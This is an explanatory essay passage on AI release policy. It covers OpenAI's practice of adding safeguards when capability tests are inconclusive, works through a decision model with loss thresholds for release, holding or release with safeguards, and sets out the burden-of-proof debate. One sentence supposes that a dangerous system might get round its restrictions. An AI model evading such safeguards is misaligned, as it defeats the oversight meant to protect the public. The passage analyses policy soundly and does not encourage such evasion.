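OpenAI has a policy of adding safeguards when its tests are inconclusive. Its safety framework has two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", and each requires its own safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that threshold, according to the system card. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, from February 2026, records the first time the company took this precaution for cyberattacks.

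In 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during a model's development as well as before its release.

In the decision model, this policy adds a third action, release with safeguards. Suppose the safeguards cause a loss of 2 units, through refused requests and lost customers, and reduce the loss from a dangerous system from 100 to 20. Release with safeguards is the best choice when the probability of danger is between 0.025 and 0.27. After a clean result from a test known to work, the probability is 0.006, so the developer should release without safeguards. After a clean result from the doubtful test, with even odds that it works, the probability is 0.055, so the developer should add safeguards.

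The phrase "cannot rule out" needs a probability threshold to be useful as a rule. Taken literally, it applies to every system and every danger, because no test lowers the probability to zero. The policy also relies on the safeguards working, and a developer who can't measure how well a system attacks computer networks may also be unable to measure how well it gets round restrictions.

### Who has to prove what

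Some campaigners for stricter AI laws object to where evaluations place the burden of proof. They argue that when experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, its developers should have to show that it won't, whereas evaluations leave outsiders to find the danger in each system. Defenders of evaluations reply that a product is usually lawful until legislators restrict it, and that a law requiring proof of safety would need working tests. Both sides can cite American drug law. Drug makers must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it, but Congress completed that requirement only in 1962, after decades of weaker rules.

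Researchers can settle such a question by statistical habit, without discussing it. Manski describes how they often test the hypothesis that a new medical treatment and the existing one work equally well, and recommend keeping the existing one unless the data reject that hypothesis. Whoever decides which option counts as the existing one therefore also decides what happens when the evidence is weak, without weighing the losses.

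In the decision model, the default is what the developer would do without a test, and it follows from the prior and the losses. With the running example's losses, a developer whose prior is 0.1 holds by default, and one whose prior is 0.05 releases. Both should follow the doubtful test if they think it has more than about an 11% chance of working. If they think the chance is lower, the first should always hold and the second should always release. Their disagreement over the default therefore affects the decision only when they don't trust the test.

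At extreme losses, even a good test can't settle the dispute. Somebody who fears extinction might set the release loss at a million units, which lowers the release threshold to about 1 in 100,000. With a prior of 0.1, repeated clean results from one test could justify release only if that person were already more than 99.99% sure that the test works. Someone who favours release could answer that the prior is far lower, that the loss from holding is more than 10 units, or that holding prevents little harm if a rival releases a similar system anyway. An argument for holding is that a developer can end a hold once a better test exists but may be unable to undo a release, so the loss from holding may be only the loss from a delay.

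The two sides may also be counting different people's losses. A developer who bears the whole loss from holding but only a tenth of the harm from a dangerous release would release at any probability of danger below 0.5, while the threshold for society as a whole is still 0.091. Legislators can narrow that gap by requiring proof of safety before release, or by making developers pay for the harm their systems cause.
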